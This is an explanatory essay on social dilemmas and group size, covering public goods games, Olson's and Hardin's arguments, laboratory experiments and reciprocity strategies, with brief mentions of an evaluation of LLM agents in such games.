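# Why cooperation that works in small groups can fail in large populations of people, animals and AI agents

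## Social dilemmas, group size and what "locally optimal" means

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by not cooperating, yet all would be better off if everyone cooperated. For example, every driver would like cleaner air, but no driver can clean it by leaving one car at home. Housemates who share a kitchen, fishing fleets that share a sea and computer programs that share a server can face the same problem. The number of participants can range from two in a household to billions for the environment (Shank, Kashima and colleagues, 2015), and habits that keep a kitchen clean often do nothing for a city's air. In the experiments reviewed in that paper, *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, cooperation sometimes rose with group size, sometimes fell and sometimes did not change.

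Two works from the 1960s made the problem famous. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless their group is quite small, or coercion or some other special device pushes them to. Olson quoted David Hume's eighteenth-century observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Three years later, in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described herdsmen sharing an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counted as nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from the extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share it. So each keeps adding animals. Both arguments are reputed to be more absolute than they are. Olson's became known as the "zero contribution thesis",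 as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted, although Olson expected some voluntary action in small groups. In a later Econlib article, *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin predicted ruin only for an "unmanaged" commons.

### The public goods game

The public goods game reduces the dilemma to arithmetic. Each of n players holds one unit and either puts it into a common pot or keeps it. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides the result equally among all n players, whether they contributed or not. If c players contribute, the payoffs are:

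- a contributor earns r × c / n
- a free rider, who takes a share and contributes nothing, earns r × c / n + 1

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 2 to test AI systems in this game. With that value, each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, so in a group of any size, everyone prefers that all contribute rather than none.

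When a member contributes one unit, it becomes two units, and the member gets back 2/n of a unit. Economists call this amount, r divided by n, the marginal per-capita return. In a group of 4 it is 0.5, so the member loses 0.5 units by contributing. In a group of 64 it is about 0.03, so the member loses about 0.97. These losses are the same whatever the other players do.

| What one member earns (r = 2) | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
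|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody contributes | 1 | 1 |
| The only free rider among contributors | 2.5 | 2.97 |
| The only contributor among free riders | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Every contribution still adds 1 to the group's total, since one unit goes in and two come out, but a larger group divides those two units among more people. The game is a social dilemma as long as r lies between 1 and n, because below 1 each contribution reduces the group's total, and above n a contributor gets back more than the unit put in. The example also depends on r staying at 2 while n grows. Shank and colleagues show that r and the marginal per-capita return cannot both stay fixed as a group grows, so anyone comparing a small group with a large one has to choose which to hold fixed.

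Another game that recurs in research on cooperation is the common-pool resource game, in which players draw on a shared stock, such as a fishery, that overuse destroys. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, the stock regrows after each round and a restrained player takes half as much as a greedy one. If every player is greedy in a single round, they permanently empty even a full stock.

In a collective-risk game, the group suffers a certain or probable loss unless enough members contribute to reach a threshold. Willis and colleagues set the threshold at half the group. If at least half contribute, every member receives 2, and those who didn't contribute also keep their unit.

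### Equilibrium, optimum, strategy and norm

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The group optimum is the outcome with the highest total payoff. In a public goods game that 64 people play once, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which gives a total payoff of 64. The optimum is for everyone to contribute fully, which gives a total of 128.

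An equilibrium can also be the best outcome for the group. If exactly half the players contribute in the collective-risk game above, a contributor who stops drops from 2 to 1 because the threshold is no longer met, and a free rider who starts contributing drops from 3 to 2. No player gains by switching, and the total payoff is as high as it can be. But "nobody contributes" is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor gives up the contribution without reaching the threshold. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, draw this contrast between linear games and threshold games. In a threshold game, the players' main difficulty is settling on one of many possible equilibria, and they may disagree about which is fair.

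Whether such a game counts as a social dilemma depends on the definition used. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* requires that each agent do better by defecting, that is, by not cooperating. *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* includes any game with at least one equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than some other outcome would. The collective-risk game meets only the second, looser definition. The difference matters in practice because a group that fails through lack of coordination needs a different remedy from one whose members all have a reason to defect.

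A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation the game can produce. When people play once, the only strategies are "contribute" and "keep". Over many rounds there are far more, including conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if enough others do. Wang and colleagues find that their linear game has a single equilibrium when people play it once and infinitely many when they repeat it forever. These usually include one in which everyone contributes everything and one in which nobody contributes.

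The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members. Another entry, *Social Norms*, describes accounts in which a norm depends on people preferring to conform if others do, and believing that others will. On that view, a norm can collapse without anyone's preferences changing if people stop expecting each other to follow it.

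### How strategies spread

Strategies spread through a population by reproduction, imitation or learning. In biology the measure of success is fitness, roughly the number of an individual's offspring that survive to reproduce, and a strategy that raises fitness becomes more common if offspring inherit it. People and software can also copy whoever earns more (payoff-biased imitation), or try out actions and repeat those that paid. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows how close imitation can come to reproduction. Pick two individuals at random. If one of them earned less than the other, let the poorer one copy the richer one's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. In a very large population chance averages out, and the share x of contributors changes at the rate

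dx/dt = x (1 − x) (π_C − π_F) / Δ

where π_C and π_F are the average payoffs of contributors and free riders and Δ is the largest payoff gap the game allows. Apart from the constant Δ, this is the replicator equation, the standard model of strategies that spread by reproduction. In the public goods game with randomly formed groups, π_C − π_F is r/n − 1, which is −0.5 for groups of 4 and −0.97 for groups of 64. Contributors therefore dwindle from any starting share short of everyone. The match with reproduction is exact only if the chance of copying rises in a straight line with the payoff gap. Fontanari notes that the popular Fermi rule, an S-shaped curve that sometimes lets people copy those who earn less, does not lead to the replicator equation.

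Individuals who copy successful groupmates can also choose differently from those who calculate their own best choice. Within a group, a free rider earns 1 more than a contributor, whatever r is. If r is 5 in a group of 4, each contributed unit returns 1.25 to its contributor, so contributing is the selfish choice and there is no dilemma. But a member who looks only at groupmates sees the free riders earning more and copies them. If everyone does this, each ends with 1 instead of 5. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) gives a general theory of such cases. Even when contributing benefits the contributor, cooperation can spread by imitation only if the population is divided into partly separate groups, so that individuals can see members of cooperative groups doing better than members of others. On some population structures, imitation can lead to more cooperation than calculation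 would.

### Three things called "size"

Many apparent contradictions about size come from using the word "size" for three different quantities. Group size, n, is the number of individuals whose choices affect each other's payoffs in one game. Population size, N, is the number of individuals from whom groups form and among whom strategies spread. The reach of an action is the number of individuals it affects, which can be far larger than n.

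Willis and colleagues hold N at 512 simulated users and vary n, with groups of 4 in one experiment and 64 in another. In *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, Eriksson and Lindgren vary both quantities in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, a close relative of the public goods game. As they raised n from 2 to 10, the stable populations became less cooperative. They then fixed n at 6 and varied N. With a hundred million individuals, the population went through regular cycles in which long stretches of high cooperation alternated with short spells when unconditional defectors were common. With ten thousand, the cycles were no longer stable, and the population switched between irregular swings and steadier mixtures of three or more strategies. Changing N therefore altered the pattern over time, but a larger N did not simply mean less cooperation.

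The quantities are easy to confuse in other models too. In *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, about 4,000 individuals live in groups that may contain subgroups, and substantial helping evolves only when the "social neighbourhood", the set of others with whom an individual can form bonds, is fairly small. A large group can still sustain helping if its subgroups are small, so the model gives no single answer on whether helping survives in large groups. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011) places players on a grid and finds that very large groups can promote cooperation, which seems to contradict Eriksson and Lindgren. But the two models address different questions. In the grid model, a larger group increases both the number of players who share payoffs and the number whose strategies a player can copy. Its players also have fixed neighbours, while Eriksson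 and Lindgren form their groups at random.

Reach is easiest to overlook because the formula for the public goods game divides the benefit among the n players and leaves out anyone else affected. Olson, for example, expected that local governments would tend to provide too little in the way of commuter roads and schools, because these also benefit people in neighbouring jurisdictions. Willis and colleagues describe AI assistants that work for different users but all draw on one online service with limited capacity. The assistants don't know each other and cannot negotiate, but if too many of them use the service heavily, it slows down for everyone.

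### Two senses of "locally optimal"

An action can be locally optimal for one individual, meaning that no other action would leave that individual better off, given what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses the phrase this way when it likens a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone ends up worse off, to "a kind of 'local optimum'". An action can also be locally optimal for a small group, meaning that it gives the group's members the highest total payoff. Shank and colleagues make the same distinction between what is most beneficial "for me" and what is most beneficial "for the entire group". In the public goods game, free riding is best for the individual and contributing is best for the group, so the claim that "locally optimal behaviour fails at scale" is unclear unless it specifies whether the behaviour is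 optimal for the individual or for the group.

We can ask whether either kind of behaviour remains good when everyone in a large population acts that way. In the example of 512 users with r = 2, if each does what is best individually, all keep their unit and earn 1 when they could have earned 2. Self-interest doesn't lead to this result in every game. If r were greater than n, selfish players would contribute and reach the optimum. For games in which people bear costs, economists measure the damage from self-interest as a ratio called the price of anarchy, which can be close to 1, meaning that self-interest does little damage.

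What is best for a small group is also best for the population if the group's actions affect only its own members, but it may not be if they harm outsiders. Suppose the 512 users are split into 128 groups of 4, and every group contributes in full. If the effects stay inside each group, everyone earns 2, and the choice that was best for each group is best for the population. Now suppose that each group's project also does 6 units of damage, spread evenly over the other 127 groups. A group that goes ahead still raises its own total from 4 to 8 and bears none of the damage it causes, so by solving its internal dilemma it becomes a free rider in a larger dilemma between groups. When all 128 go ahead, each group makes 8 and loses 6 to the others' projects. Its members end up with 0.5 each, half of what they would have had if nobody had cooperated.

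Even without any such damage, behaviour that is good when everyone adopts it may not last. In a group of 4 where all contribute, the first member to stop sees their payoff rise from 2 to 2.5. In a group of 64, it rises to 2.97, and each of the other 63 members loses only about 0.03, which they may not notice.

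## How each member's stake changes as the group grows

A member who contributes one unit loses 0.5 in the group of 4 and 0.97 in the group of 64. Olson's pessimism about large groups starts from this difference. He also argued that hardly anyone notices what one member of a large group does, and that large groups are harder to organise.

### Olson's three reasons

Suppose dredging a harbour costs 100 and is worth 1,000 in total to the shipping companies that use it. If 5 companies share the traffic equally, each gains 200, so any one of them would profit from paying the whole bill. If 20 companies share it, each gains 50 and none would. In general, a member who receives a fraction F of a total benefit V profits from paying the whole cost C if F × V is greater than C. With n equal members, F is 1/n, so the condition fails here once there are 10 companies.

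In a large group, a single contribution is also too small for others to notice, so if one company in a thousand doesn't pay, the rest don't change what they do. Cullity's encyclopedia entry, *The Free Rider Problem*, lists this as one of three conditions that together can give every member a reason not to contribute. The other two are that each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, and that a member who contributes is likely to give up more than they get back. Olson thought that even unselfish people would give up contributing in a large group. He said a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail would seem "more of a crank than a saint" (quoted in Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019, *Public good provision by large groups*).

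This second reason applies only to someone who wants to make a visible difference to somebody. An altruist who adds up everyone's benefit has as much reason to contribute in the larger group if r stays at 2, because a contributed unit becomes two units whether 4 people share them or 64.

Larger groups are also harder to organise. Before anyone can hire a dredger, the companies have to find one another, agree on a plan and divide the bill. Five companies form 10 pairs that might disagree, while 100 companies form 4,950. So a group of 100 may never start a project, even if each member would gain as much from it as each member of a group of five would. Members of small groups also have a social incentive to cooperate, because they know each other and care what the others think of them.

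### When some members gain enough to pay

Olson made an exception for what he called a "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains more from the good than its full cost. If one company carries half of the harbour's traffic, it gains 500 from dredging that costs 100, so it will pay for the dredging even if a thousand small boats use the deeper channel for free.

The group may still end up with too little of the good. Suppose a second metre of depth also costs 100 and is worth 400 in total, and a third costs 100 and is worth 150. The big company gains 200 from the second metre, so it pays for it. It would gain only 75 from the third, so it doesn't pay for that one, although all the users together would gain more than it costs. Olson called this pattern, in which the largest member pays and the small ones benefit without paying, the exploitation of the great by the small.

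In 1988 the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that larger groups have an advantage because they have more resources and more people who might contribute. If one company in 50 is big enough to pay for the dredging by itself, a random set of 5 companies has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a random set of 100 has about an 87% chance. The argument works only if the extra companies don't reduce what the dredging is worth to the big one.

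The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry *The Free Rider Problem*, since replaced by Cullity's, extends the exception from one member to a subgroup that would benefit even if only its own members contributed. In the public goods game with r = 2 and 64 players, 33 contributors each end up with 1.03, slightly more than the 1 they would have if nobody contributed. But each of the 33 would do better still by dropping out, and they cannot withdraw together to punish the 31 free riders without losing their own gains.

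### Two ways for a group to grow

Whether a member's return falls as the group grows depends on the good. If r stays fixed, the marginal per-capita return shrinks as members join. This happens with a cash bonus that a team divides and with a good that gets crowded as more members use it. For the return to stay fixed, r has to grow in proportion to n. A lighthouse comes close, because an extra ship benefits from the same lamp without reducing the benefit to the others, so the total benefit rises. Shank and colleagues base their explanation of the conflicting findings on group size on a similar distinction, between properties of a dilemma that determine what one member gets and those that determine what the group gets.

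| | Group of 4 | Group of 100, r fixed | Group of 100, return fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication factor (r) | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Marginal per-capita return | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Loss from contributing one unit | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Each member's gain if all contribute rather than none | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Contributors needed for each to break even | 2 | 50 | 2 |

Free riding is still the selfish choice in all three columns. But in the last column, two contributors can cover each other's costs in a group of any size, and the reward when everyone cooperates is 49 times as large as in the group of 4. Olson's first reason applies to the middle column but not to the last.

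Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, study an n-person prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator pays a cost c to provide a benefit b, split equally among the other n − 1 players. Cooperators get nothing back from their own cooperation, so each loses c by cooperating whether 2 people play or 11. If everyone cooperates, each player gains b − c at every group size. As the group grows, only b/(n − 1), the amount one cooperator gives to each of the others, shrinks.

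### Thresholds and benefits that level off

If a good requires a minimum number of contributors, a contribution matters only when it is pivotal, which happens when the group is exactly one contributor short. Suppose that half the group has to contribute and that each of the other members does so with probability 0.5. A member is then pivotal with probability 0.375 in a group of 4 and about 0.10 in a group of 64. If the others contribute with probability 0.3, the figures are 0.44 and 0.0006. In the large group, a contribution is almost always wasted unless members can predict each other closely. If they can, group size no longer matters. For example, when exactly 31 of the other 63 members have committed to contributing, the next contributor is certain to be pivotal.

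Some thresholds don't rise with the size of the group. If a project needs ten volunteers and each person volunteers with probability 0.3, a group of 20 has about a 5% chance of finding enough, while a group of 100 is almost certain to. This assumes that people in the larger group are equally willing, and they may not be. In the volunteer's dilemma, one contributor is enough to give everyone a benefit b, and volunteering costs c. Consider the equilibrium in which all n players volunteer with the same probability. Each has to be indifferent between volunteering and waiting, so the probability that none of the other n − 1 players volunteers must equal c/b. The probability that nobody at all volunteers is then

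(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If c is half of b, the probability that nobody acts is 25% with two players and 46% with ten.

Other goods provide no further benefit once contributions reach a certain amount. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood after an attack. Each litre up to the fiftieth can save a life, and further litres add nothing. In a city of a million people, even a low rate of donation would supply enough blood, so it would not be a failure of cooperation.

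### Laboratory groups of up to 100

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10. Larger groups were less efficient when each member's return on a contribution fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, groups of 10 did at least as well as groups of 4. Ten people are still a small group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of up to 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students. In each of ten rounds, a student divided 50 tokens between a private account, which paid one cent per token, and a group account. With a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, size made no clear difference.

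The grading scheme and missed rounds may explain part of this result. Most of the students played for up to 3 points on their course grade. To give every group the same range of rewards, the experimenters rescaled each student's earnings between the lowest and highest amounts possible in that student's group, and the highest amount is far greater in a large group. With a return of 0.30, contributing everything in every round lowered a student's grade by about 1.3 points in a group of 4 but only about 0.07 in a group of 100. Students also had several days to log in for each round, and the software counted a missed round as a contribution of zero. Missed rounds reached 60% in the groups of 4 with the lower return, more than in the groups of 100. But three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single sitting contributed even more than the groups of 40 that played for grades, so these features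 cannot explain the whole result.

Isaac and colleagues also tested groups of 40 with a return of 0.03. Their contributions fell to the low levels of the small groups with a return of 0.30. r is 1.2 in both the group of 40 and the group of 4, so with r fixed, a tenfold increase in size made little difference. The researchers suggest that people contribute partly as a signal, hoping that others will follow. For one contributed token to pay off, each of the others has to contribute 0.78 tokens in the group of 4 and 0.83 in the group of 40, but only 0.02 in a group of 100 with a return of 0.30.

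Barcelo and Capraro recruited Americans online, gave each 10 cents and had them play only once, which removed any reason to signal. The return was 0.5. The 62 people in groups of 4 contributed 3.92 cents on average, and the 66 people in groups of 40 contributed 6.91. The share who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%. In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) also found that groups of 8 contributed more than groups of 4 when the return was low. When the return was high, the larger groups did not contribute more, and Weimann and colleagues report that they contributed less in later rounds. Barcelo and Capraro cite a meta-analysis of 27 experiments that found a moderate positive effect of group size, significant only at the 10% level.

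Weimann and colleagues provide the best evidence for comparing the two ways of growing. They linked four German laboratories and had 5,160 students play ten rounds for cash, with eight groups for each combination of size and return. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of what players could have given, with r in brackets.

| Return | 8 players | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
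| 0.02 | | | | | 11.1 (1.2) | 13.4 (2) |
| 0.04 | | | 10.3 (1.2) | 15.5 (1.6) | 20.2 (2.4) | 22.8 (4) |
| 0.06 | | 12.0 (1.2) | 19.5 (1.8) | 19.0 (2.4) | 26.0 (3.6) | |
| 0.12 | | | 25.6 (3.6) | 30.6 (4.8) | | |
| 0.25 | 26.9 (2) | | | | | |

Along each row the return stays fixed, and contributions rise with every increase in group size except one, where they barely change. Cells with the same r don't show this consistent rise. With r at 1.2, groups of 20, 30 and 60 contributed 12.0%, 10.3% and 11.1%. Groups of 60 contributed about as much as groups of 40 with r at 2.4, and about as much as groups of 30 with r at 3.6. With r at 2, groups of 100 contributed 13.4%, half as much as groups of 8.

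Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups with a tiny return can provide a public good as well as small groups can. In their main comparison, groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed 22.8% and groups of 8 with a return of 0.25 contributed 26.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But r was twice as high in the larger groups. The experiment refutes the prediction that contributions vanish when the return is close to zero. People still responded to a lower return, since cutting it from 0.04 to 0.02 in groups of 100 reduced contributions by about two fifths.

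To explain the pattern, the researchers propose that people cooperate more when the advantage of cooperating is easier to see. They measure this by the return minus 1/n, which equals (r − 1)/n, the group's net gain from one contributed unit divided by the number of members. Groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 both score 0.01, and they contributed similar amounts, 12.0% and 13.4%. Models built on the measure and its square fitted best in 8 of 12 analyses. The researchers devised the measure after seeing their first results but tested it on new groups, which strengthens the evidence for it. Their explanation is still a guess, because they did not measure what players noticed.

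Other results with r fixed are just as mixed. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) held r at 1.6 in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* and found that groups of 20 contributed less than groups of 4, but groups of 40 did not differ significantly from either.

### When only the effect on others shrinks

In the n-person prisoner's dilemma, Barcelo and Capraro found that people cooperated less in the larger groups, the opposite of their result for the public goods game. With a benefit (b) of 30 cents and a cost (c) of 10 cents, 41% of people cooperated in pairs and 26% in groups of 11. Cooperating cost each person the same in both, so a rising personal cost cannot explain the drop. The result fits Olson's claim that people give up when nobody would notice their contribution. But the evidence is thin because only about 75 people played in each condition, the difference only just reached statistical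 significance (p = 0.04), and a pair may be a special case, since all the benefit goes to one identifiable person. They cite a repeated game in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, while groups of three, four and five cooperated about equally.

Standard models of unselfish behaviour have trouble explaining both results. If people care about the total payoff as well as their own, they should contribute more in larger public goods games, where each unit contributed does more good. Group size should not affect their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator always turns 10 cents into 30. A common model in which people dislike earning more or less than others predicts that increasing group size will reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and have no effect in the public goods game.

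Barcelo and Capraro prefer a model in which players imagine that everyone has agreed to cooperate and then estimate the risk that somebody backs out. In their prisoner's dilemma, the model sets the chance that a given player backs out at c/b, or one third. The chance that no other player backs out is therefore (2/3)^(n − 1), which is 67% in a pair and under 2% in a group of 11. The model predicts the right direction of change in both games, but its numbers are far off. It predicts no cooperation in groups of 11, where a quarter of people cooperated, partly because it treats a single defection as if everybody had defected. One defector among eleven costs each cooperator only 3 cents.

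### Do middle-sized groups do best?

Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, tested a public good whose benefit stops growing after 10 people cooperate. Every cooperator paid 10 cents, and each of the first 10 gave everyone in the group, themselves included, 5 cents. The researchers assigned 1,195 people to groups of twelve sizes from 3 to 100. The share who cooperated rose by roughly 23 percentage points between groups of 3 and groups of 15, then fell by about 15 points between groups of 15 and groups of 100.

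The evidence that cooperation rises with group size is stronger than the evidence that it then peaks. A simple curve with a single bend did not fit the data significantly, so Capraro and Barcelo split the groups at size 15, where they had seen the most cooperation, and fitted a line to each side. Choosing the split after seeing the data makes a peak look more certain than it is. The fall in cooperation in larger groups isn't necessarily a failure, because a group of 100 needs only 10 cooperators to reach the best total, and each additional cooperator wastes 10 cents.

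Pereda and colleagues looked for the same peak but had each person play at every group size. Over about four months, participants made eight decisions, starting in groups of 40 and ending in groups of 5, and did not see any results until the end. The benefit levelled off at 10 cooperators for half of them and at 20 for the rest. Of the 200 people recruited, 107 finished. Cooperation was higher in larger groups, with no peak in the middle, and the levelling point made no difference. About half of the participants never cooperated and about a tenth always did, so the effect of size came from the minority whose choices varied.

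Because the groups always shrank, a gradual loss of goodwill over the four months would have produced the same pattern as a real effect of group size. The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to. Capraro and Barcelo's figures imply that cooperation should fall by only about 4 points between groups of 15 and 40, which is too little for an experiment with 107 people to detect reliably.

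Most field studies find that middle-sized groups cooperate most, according to Capraro and Barcelo. Pereda and colleagues cite examples from forest management in the Himalaya and from small-scale fisheries, but they also list a forest study from the Indian Himalaya that found more cooperation in larger groups and one from Nepal that found an ambiguous or insignificant effect of group size. In China's Wolong Nature Reserve, where groups of households monitor the forest, Barcelo and Capraro report that each household put in the most effort in middle-sized groups.

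A ceiling on the benefit could produce such a peak, since a forest needs only a limited amount of patrolling. Enforcement could also produce one if a group needs enough members to share the work of watching but few enough to keep track of each other. Field data rarely separate these explanations, because nobody assigns village sizes at random and a village with a richer forest may have attracted more households. Isaac and colleagues add that field researchers cannot observe what the good is worth to each person, so they cannot calculate how far a group falls short of its best outcome.

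### What survives once the return is controlled

Larger groups don't always cooperate less. When each member's return stays the same, larger groups usually contribute at least as large a share as small ones. When r stays the same and the return shrinks, contributions sometimes fall and sometimes don't, with the clearest fall between groups of 8 and groups of 100. Olson was therefore right that a smaller stake discourages people, but the experiments don't support his expectation that contributions disappear.

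His claim that larger groups fall further short of the best outcome can hold even when larger groups cooperate more. In Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game, people in groups of 4 kept about 6 of their 10 cents, and each missed out on about 6 cents compared with full cooperation. People in groups of 40 kept 3 cents, but each cent they kept would have become 20 if contributed, so each person missed out on about 59 cents.

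These games also leave out much of what Olson was writing about. The players are identical, so no group is privileged. They cannot talk, which removes the social advantages of a small group, and the experimenter has already organised them, which removes an important disadvantage of a large one. The rules state exactly what each contribution produces, whereas a citizen deciding whether to cut emissions or join a union has to guess. Generosity costs little when the stakes are 10 cents. A group of 100 is also tiny compared with a country. If r stayed at 2 among a million people, a contributor would get back two millionths of each unit contributed.

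A single decision is also weak evidence of how long cooperation lasts. In the experiment by Weimann and colleagues, with r at 2, contributions fell from 42% in the first round to 13% in the tenth in groups of 8, and from 32% to 4% in groups of 100. Conditional cooperators reduce their contributions when they learn that others are giving less, and *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2025) describes their behaviour as the most common in social dilemmas.

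## Why reciprocity weakens with more players

When conditional cooperators cut their contributions because others gave less, they may be giving up, or they may be trying to make free riding unprofitable. Trying to make free riding unprofitable this way often works between two people but rarely in a group, because cutting contributions hurts everyone who benefits from them, including other cooperators.

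### Tit-for-tat between two players

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The review *Game theory in biology* credits much of biologists' interest in reciprocity to a 1971 article by Robert Trivers and a 1981 article by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton.

Suppose each player can pay 10 cents in each round to give the other 30. Two cooperators each gain 20 cents a round. A player who defects against tit-for-tat gains 30 cents once, then nothing for as long as they keep defecting. To restore cooperation, they have to cooperate for one round while the other player defects, which costs them 10 cents. A player who defects once and then restores cooperation therefore gains 20 cents over two rounds, instead of the 40 they would have gained by cooperating in both.

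Whether that deters them depends on w, the weight on the next round, which can represent the probability that there will be one. A player gains by defecting only if w is below 1/3. Above that, tit-for-tat is what Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, call a partner strategy, meaning that its user is never the first to defect and the other player earns most by cooperating fully. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* reports that tit-for-tat and similar strategies often achieve high cooperation in experiments with pairs, in contrast to the results of public goods games.

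### Retaliation without a target

In a group, a player cannot withhold cooperation from one member without withholding it from the rest. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) gives this as the reason conditional cooperation has limited power in groups. For example, in the public goods game with r = 2 and one free rider, a contributor in a group of 4 might retaliate by keeping their unit. Each of the other three players then loses 0.5, so two thirds of the damage falls on the two other contributors. In a group of 64, each of the other players loses about 0.03, and the 62 other contributors bear 98% of the damage.

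Retaliation also looks exactly like free riding. The retaliator in the group of 64 saves 0.97 by not contributing, and the other members see one fewer contribution but cannot tell why. If they stop contributing in response, cooperation breaks down even though only one person set out to exploit it. Punishing individuals avoids this problem, but it requires members to know who did what.

### Cooperation can still be an equilibrium

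The threat to stop contributing can nevertheless work in a group of any size if everyone carries it out together. Suppose that all players use the grim trigger strategy: contribute until anyone fails to, then never contribute again. If nobody deviates, each player earns r in every round, which is worth r/(1 − w) in total. A player who keeps their unit earns r(n − 1)/n + 1 in that round and 1 in every later round. Contributing is at least as good if

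r/(1 − w) ≥ r(n − 1)/n + 1 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to

w ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1))

With r = 2, w must be at least 0.33 in a group of 4 and 0.49 in a group of 64. The minimum w rises with group size but never exceeds 1/r, which is 0.5 here. If r instead grows with the group so that the marginal per-capita return stays at 0.5, the minimum w falls to 1/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 100 players.

Larger groups still have a cooperative equilibrium, but in a group of 64 it depends on everyone using the same unforgiving strategy without making a mistake.

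### Slips and free riders

Suppose each player accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time. With n players, the probability that nobody slips in a given round is 0.99^n, which is 0.96 for 4 players and 0.53 for 64. Under grim trigger, the first slip ends cooperation for good. On average, that slip happens in about round 25 with 4 players and about round 2 with 64.

Free riders cause even more trouble. If 90% of a population are conditional cooperators and the rest are free riders, the probability that a random group has no free riders is 0.66 for a group of 4 and about 0.001 for a group of 64. In groups of 64, grim trigger would almost always end cooperation after the first round.

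Players can try to solve the first problem by forgiving. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* studies players who contribute only if everyone did the same thing in the previous round, whether that was contributing or keeping their units. After a slip, they all keep their units for one round and then start contributing again. If slips of either kind happen 1% of the time, groups of 4 attempt to cooperate in 96% of rounds and groups of 64 in only 53%. In the larger group, the short punishment also no longer deters free riding. A free rider gains 0.97 immediately and loses the next cooperative round, which is worth 1 more than a round without contributions. But slips by the other 63 players would have prevented that cooperative round nearly half the time anyway.

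In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025), players respond to how consistent actions have been over the whole interaction, and they cooperate more with each other than all-or-none players do.

To keep cooperating despite permanent free riders, players need to tolerate some of them. If conditional cooperators in a group of 64 tolerate up to 10 free riders, 95% of random groups have few enough for cooperation to continue, compared with 0.1% if they tolerate none. But a typical group has only 6 or 7 permanent free riders, so three or four conditional cooperators could also stop contributing without causing the others to stop, and each would save 0.97 a round.

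Proportional tit-for-tat avoids a sharp cut-off by having each player contribute with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed last round. If one player never contributes, the others' contributions shrink by a third each round in a group of 4 but by only 1/63 in a group of 64, so the free rider can exploit the large group for a long time. With r = 2, permanent free riding becomes unprofitable when the weight on the next round reaches 0.6 for 4 players and 0.98 for 64. For the larger group, that means a game that lasts about 62 rounds on average. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, which simulates a family of strategies that includes this one, also finds that their evolutionary success depends critically on group size.

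Group members may fail to contribute because they are unable to, rather than by choice or mistake. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model this case in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*. In their model, enlarging the group can raise or lower the incentive to contribute.

### Can reciprocity evolve in large groups?

In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether natural selection would favour reciprocity when more than two individuals interact. In their model, individuals from a large population form groups of n and play a repeated n-person prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round and continue as long as at least a certain number of others cooperated in the previous round. Everyone else always defects, and individuals who earn more leave more offspring.

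Reciprocators' tolerance threshold is the number of other players who must cooperate for them to keep cooperating. If they require everyone else to cooperate, defectors can exploit them for at most one round, but a single defector ends cooperation. A lower threshold sustains cooperation in more groups but lets defectors in those groups free-ride.

Whatever the threshold, reciprocators have trouble spreading when they are rare. A lone reciprocator among defectors gives something up by cooperating in the first round and gets nothing back. Rare reciprocators can spread only if they meet each other more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment. Relatives who live together are the standard example.

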